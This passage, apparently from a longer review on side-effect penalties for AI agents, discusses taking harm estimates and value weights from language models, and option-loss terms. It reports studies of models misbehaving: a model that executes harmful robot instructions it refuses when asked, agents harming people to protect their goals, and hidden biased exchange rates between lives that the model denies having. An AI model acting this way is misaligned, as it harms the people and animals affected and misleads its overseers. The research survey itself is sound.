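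Mistakes about people's preferences may also do less harm in a penalty's weights than in a reward. If a robot wrongly infers that people dislike pigeons and adds this to its reward, it has a reason to get rid of them. If the designer uses the inferred preferences only to weight losses, and sets negative weights to zero, the robot fails to protect pigeons but gains nothing by killing them. This also avoids a possible drawback that Shah and colleagues saw in their method, that the robot might start picking apples when Alice has asked it to do something else.

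Learning a weight of zero can still be worse than learning nothing. In the room with the distant vase, the agent that had tried to infer Alice's preferences broke the vase, while the agent that knew nothing about them spared it. A designer could guard against this by giving every state or goal a small weight at the start and letting the agent only increase it. This would give some protection to the distant vase, and to a pigeon that nobody has ever fed. However, the agent would also make detours around things that nobody wants.

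Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn that a designer who tries to specify values for every situation faces the problem impact measures were supposed to avoid, that reward functions are easy to get wrong. Rough weights are enough for a household robot, because a vase and a cat both matter more to its owner than a few seconds' delay. But Holtman's car needs a number for how many pigeons count as much as a cat, and an agent that learned human values in general would have to find the same number.

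## Taking object knowledge and value weights from language models

In a classic AI safety example, an AI that has to make dinner finds no food in the fridge and cooks the family cat. When Krakovna, Turner and Holtman had their exchange in 2020, a designer who wanted to prevent this had to specify that the cat matters or have the agent learn it from the household. Language models have made this much easier. People write a lot about their pets, and a model trained on that text can distinguish a pedestrian, a cat and a pigeon. When prompted, it can also state that most people would save the pedestrian first.

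In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) retell the story of the cat. They write that researchers began to talk less about the problem of teaching AI human values because many believed that language models could already approximate shared norms. The paper's results suggest that the problem persists.

### From a camera image to a penalty

A designer could use a language model that also accepts images to compute a weighted penalty in four steps:

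1. The model lists who and what is in the scene.
2. For each possible action, and for doing nothing, it estimates the probability that each of them comes to harm.
3. It gives each harm a value weight.
4. An ordinary program compares each action with doing nothing, multiplies any increase in risk by the weight, and adds up the results.

As a formula, this is

Penalty(a) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(pⱼ(a) − pⱼ(∅), 0)

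Here pⱼ(a) is the probability of harm to individual j after action a, pⱼ(∅) is the probability if the agent does nothing, and wⱼ is the weight. The following example uses invented figures. A delivery robot can wait, drive along the pavement, or cross a lawn where a cat is stalking a pigeon.

| Victim | Weight | Risk if the robot waits | Risk on the pavement | Risk on the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
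| Person | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Cat | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Pigeon | 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Penalty | | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The cat may catch the pigeon whatever the robot does, so the robot is penalized only for the 40 percentage points that crossing the lawn adds to that risk. It crosses the lawn if both routes earn the same reward. If the cat's weight were 15, the lawn's penalty would be 1.15 and the robot would take the pavement. A mistake in an earlier step matters just as much, since the lawn's penalty would drop to 0.4 if the model overlooked the cat.

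### How well current systems do the first steps

In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) tested language models on household hazards that nobody had asked them about. In one task, the robot has to microwave a slice of potato, but the microwave contains a metal spoon and one of the potatoes has expired. The models received a written description of every object, so they didn't need to recognize objects in images.

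In the first test, nine models judged 1,000 single actions as safe or unsafe. The best, Qwen3-32B, was right 92.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro recognized 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also rejected more than a fifth of the safe ones. The second test was much harder. The models had to write complete plans for 243 tasks, with an average of 12 possible hazards in each scene. Gemini 3 Pro's plans achieved the goal without any hazard in 35.8% of the tasks. With safe example plans, written guidelines and a chance to revise, the model reached 78.2%, and no other model got above 64%. Qwen3-32B, the best judge of single actions, never got above about 31%.

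Farag and colleagues also took a kind of value weight from language models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 independently score the severity of 41 causes of hazards from 1 to 10, and the two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.94. Three human judges from the researchers' own organization then compared 30 pairs of hazards from different severity levels, and the majority agreed with the scores on 28 pairs. This is encouraging, although pairs from different levels are easier to rank than close cases.

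The researchers used these scores only to analyze the results. As weights in a penalty, they would have a serious limitation, because eleven hazards with a score of 1 would outweigh one with a score of 10. The categories are fire, electricity, damage to objects, injury and hygiene, so they don't distinguish an injured person from an injured cat. The models' caution didn't consistently increase with severity either. They recognized a smaller share of the "high" hazards, such as switching on a microwave with a sponge inside, than of hazards overall. Even with the extra help, plans by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 triggered roughly 15% of the hazards at that level.

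Other tests show a similar gap between recognizing harm and avoiding it. In *IS-Bench* (2025), where dangers arise during ordinary chores, agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that only blocking dangerous actions doesn't solve this, because it also stops the chore. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate software. Its hazards, which involve matters such as allergies, pregnancy and drug interactions, become visible only when the agent combines two harmless facts. According to the paper's full title, the agents know about the harm and commit it anyway.

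### Knowledge that an agent doesn't use

A small experiment with a real robot arm suggests one reason for this gap. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than those in CAPSafe, control the arm. Software repeatedly prompted the model for the next movement toward the user's goal. The instructions were to put chocolate (which is toxic to cats) on a cat's food platter, unlabeled vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl, and a knife in a toy basket.

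The model attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in four, including one with the chocolate. The other attempts failed because the arm was clumsy. Grover then gave the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15, naming the harm each time, and accepted all 15 harmless versions. While controlling the arm, it had mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 calls. In one, it wrote that it should make sure no cats were around, but it didn't do so.

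These harms were part of the instructions, so they aren't strictly side effects. Grover also tested only one model, didn't run the check in a live control loop, and didn't try adding a safety reminder to the instructions. But the result gives designers a good reason to compute the penalty separately, because a program that requests a harm estimate before every action doesn't rely on the model mentioning harm while planning how to grip a tablet.

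Several recent systems have a separate check, but they don't rank the victims. *LEASH* (2026) describes gates that give a robot's planned action a safety score and compare it with a fixed threshold. The planner receives only the gate's decision. In Holtman's example, a gate would presumably block all three choices, leaving the planner no way to find the least bad one. The labels for evaluating the robot don't rank harms either, since an arm about to hit a person and an arm that strikes the tabletop both count as "HARM". *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives a household robot a rule against instructions that create a foreseeable injury hazard "to a person or animal", which covers both equally.

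Written rules can still improve a model's judgment. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that putting a generated "constitution", a list of rules for safe behavior, in a model's prompt raised its alignment score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Its successor, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), bases its injury scenarios on real hospital reports, which are a good source for injuries to people but presumably not for injuries to animals.

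*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) also tests an explicit penalty for side effects, using language-model agents that do favors for one another. Some of these are "trap" favors, which can harm a team that isn't present. When the researchers penalized this harm, the share of trap favors that caused it fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favors the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty applied directly to harm to the absent team, so the researchers didn't have to infer that harm from lost options.

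### Exchange rates between lives

Even perfect predictions of harm would leave the third step, assigning the weights. Mazeika and colleagues developed a way to measure the weights implied by a model's choices. They show the model two outcomes, ask which it would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer. They ask in both orders, so that a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent. From many such answers they estimate a utility for each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

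P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

To get exchange rates, they vary the number N of each good and fit a curve:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

Two quantities have the same value if their utilities are equal. By this method, about ten lives in the United States had the same value as one in Japan for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and about ten Christian lives had the same value as one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may answer that it has no such preference if asked directly.

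A designer shouldn't copy weights like these into a car. The method's exchange rates are also less precise than they look, partly because of the shape of the curve. If a is 2 and b is 5 for humans, and a is 1 and b is 3 for cats (invented values), one human is worth about 7 cats, but ten humans are worth about 740, so no single weight can represent the exchange rate. The logarithm also makes each additional life count for less, much as relative reachability does with each additional vase.

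Small errors in the utilities can also have large effects on the exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with different wordings, labels, typing errors and seven languages, and found that the utilities correlated strongly throughout. But their utilities range from about −3 to 3, and if a is 0.3 for two goods, a shift of only 0.2 in one of the curves nearly doubles the exchange rate (e^(0.2/0.3) ≈ 1.95). Two versions of a question could therefore give highly correlated utilities but exchange rates of 500 and 1,000 cats per person.

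The forced choice may also affect the answers, as it did in Bigman and Gray's studies of people. A model limited to answering "A" or "B" has no option for counting two lives equally.

### Humans against animals

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave seven language models some dilemmas that psychologists had given to people. In one set, two boats are sinking and the model can save only one, or answer that it can't decide. One boat holds a human and the other holds 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs, and some versions reverse the numbers. The models nearly always saved the human, even when the other boat held 100 animals. They did this more consistently than American adults, and far more consistently than children aged five to nine.

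This gives the ranking most people want, but it doesn't show how many animals a model treats as equal to one person. The score for each choice rises with the logarithm of the number of animals, and a model that always saves the human gets the maximum of 14.96. A model that values a person at 101 dogs would get the same score as one that would let any number of dogs drown to save a person.

The preference for humans disappeared in the dilemmas about a human and a chimpanzee who need the same medicine. When the description gave them equal mental capacities, all seven models rated saving either as equally right. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacity, five of the seven favored the chimpanzee, whereas people had still favored the human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. But they warn that the description may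 have caused this result by drawing attention to capacity, and they don't know whether models would respond the same way to a clearly irrelevant feature.

The model's priorities may depend on how the program describes a potential victim, which is a serious problem for the designer of a penalty. If the program describes the victim as "a person", the model may give them priority over 100 dogs. If it adds that the person has a severe mental impairment, the model may put a capable animal first. Leaving out such details would help, but then the designer has partly decided what should matter.

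The models also distinguished between kinds of animals in the way many people in Western countries do. When Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, the models accepted the harm in 59.4% of cases on average. They objected in 95% of cases when the animals were cats, dogs and dolphins. In another test, 17 models read 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket, and classified 86% as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. Newer and more capable models were not consistently more likely to condemn the statements. A related benchmark by Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) used Reddit and synthetic questions to study the risk that models' answers lead to harm to animals.

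None of these dilemmas involves working out how many pigeons count as much as a cat. Researchers have also given the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models, first in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) and then in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), but this probably wouldn't provide that number either.

### What a model prefers, reports and does

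Most of these studies measure what a model itself chooses or judges to be right. A penalty instead needs an account of how people rank harms, which a designer could ask the model for directly. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that the psychological surveys they used are in the models' training data. If so, it is harder to interpret the models' answers as their own values, but this could help a designer who only wants to know what the surveys found. Where nobody has surveyed people, as with most pairs of wild animals, the model has to extrapolate.

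Stated rankings also predict behavior imperfectly. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. Even the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility only somewhat more than 60% of the time. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) compares rankings with behavior more directly. The researchers first have a model choose between pairs of harms, and use its choices to place the harms on a common scale. The harms range from threatening to reveal someone's minor embarrassing mistake to switching off a hospital's patient monitors for an hour. The model then works as an agent in situations where its assigned goal conflicts with avoiding one of these harms. In some versions the researchers state the harm, and in others the model has to infer it from the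 facts.

This gap matters less if the program reads the weights out once and stores them, because it then applies the same numbers to every action. A person can also inspect the stored weights. Anyone who saw a table with ten American lives equal to one Japanese life would correct it, but nobody would notice the same rate inside an agent that only chose actions. This is a practical form of the advantage Krakovna saw in keeping impact separate from the rest of the reward.

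### Whose ranking to use

Correcting the table requires a standard. Mazeika and colleagues suggest a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate on a question together. They tested the idea with a simulated assembly, in which language models played the citizens. Each citizen's age, job, income and other details came from US census data, and the researchers assigned each of them to one of the two main political parties at random. After they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the assembly's choices, its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that designers can change a model's choices considerably, but it is much weaker evidence that the new choices are those of Americans. Drivers in Hong Kong or Italy may also want different choices.

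The language of the prompt could also affect the weights. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that a model's moral choices resemble those of the people who speak the language of the prompt. If so, translating a car's software could change how it weighs harms. Mazeika and colleagues found strong agreement across languages, but over outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, so the weight given to pets could still differ by language.

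Jotautaitė and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether designers should copy people's ranking at all. If speciesism is unjustifiable, or society at least undervalues farmed animals, they think designers should reduce this bias in language models. On a questionnaire that measures speciesism from 1 to 7, Americans had averaged about 3.6, while the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. A designer who wants to match public opinion would treat that difference as an error, but one who agrees with Jotautaitė and colleagues would welcome it, and no test of accuracy can settle which designer is right.

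### Keeping an option-loss term

Learned weights can be wrong, so a designer might also keep a penalty on lost options. The main reason is that a model may give zero weight to something it doesn't recognize. For example, a cleaning robot that mistakes an urn of ashes for an old jar may assign no harm to emptying it. Emptying the urn is irreversible, so the penalty applies whatever the robot labels it, as long as the state description includes the contents. The penalty also covers power-seeking, which a list of harms to people and animals could easily miss.

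A second check is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. In CAPSafe, the models reviewed their own plans for hazards before carrying them out but still left 57% of the hazards they encountered unresolved. Another language model trained on much the same text might overlook many of the same things. A measure of reachability computed from a separate model of the world would probably fail in different cases.

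The main argument against the extra term is that it distorts the ranking, because by the symmetry argument it tends to add the same amount for each death, whoever the victim is. The table starts from learned weights of 100 for a human, 5 for a cat and 1 for a pigeon.

| Added for each death | Human | Cat | Pigeon | Cats per human | Pigeons per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
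| 0.1 | 100.1 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 19.6 | 91 |
| 1 | 101 | 6 | 2 | 16.8 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 110 | 15 | 11 | 7.3 | 10 |

An option-loss penalty large enough to protect the urn reliably may therefore make people count for much less relative to pigeons. The designer can avoid this by using the larger of the two penalties for each harm instead of adding them. With an option-loss penalty of 0.5, the learned weights for the human, the cat and the pigeon would stay the same, and a short detour would still be worthwhile to protect the urn, but also to protect real rubbish.

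*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, combines the two kinds of term differently. Its agent has five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, causing little impact, and doing its task. The impact term is a version of AUP for an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. It compares the expected value of each auxiliary goal before and after an action and averages the changes. For the task, Nayebi suggests an ordinary reward learned from human or AI feedback. But he argues that training a language model on such feedback alone merges every norm into a single number, so low impact isn't guaranteed to take priority when it conflicts with the task.

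This order suits corrigibility but would be a poor way to choose between victims. Human preferences about pigeons and people would enter mainly through the learned reward, which has the lowest priority. If hitting a pigeon changed the agent's attainable values by 0.30 and hitting a person changed them by 0.29, an agent with a wide enough gap between its priorities would hit the person, however strongly the learned reward favored hitting the pigeon. In Nayebi's design, the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, so someone could usually reject that choice, but not in the last second before a collision.

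The option-loss term is also hard to compute for a language model, because its world is too large to calculate reachability exactly. Nayebi suggests measuring distances in the model's internal representations, which takes only a single pass through the network, though he acknowledges that scaling this from chats of about 4,000 tokens to agents that use tools for hours will require richer data. This would also make the option-loss term less independent of the learned weight. If the model represents the ashes as dust in an old jar, a distance computed from that representation may be as small as the weight. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites an alternative by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), whose agents used the order in which observations usually occur to learn which actions are reversible. A robot could learn in this way that full jars become empty and rarely fill up again,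 whatever it believes is in them.
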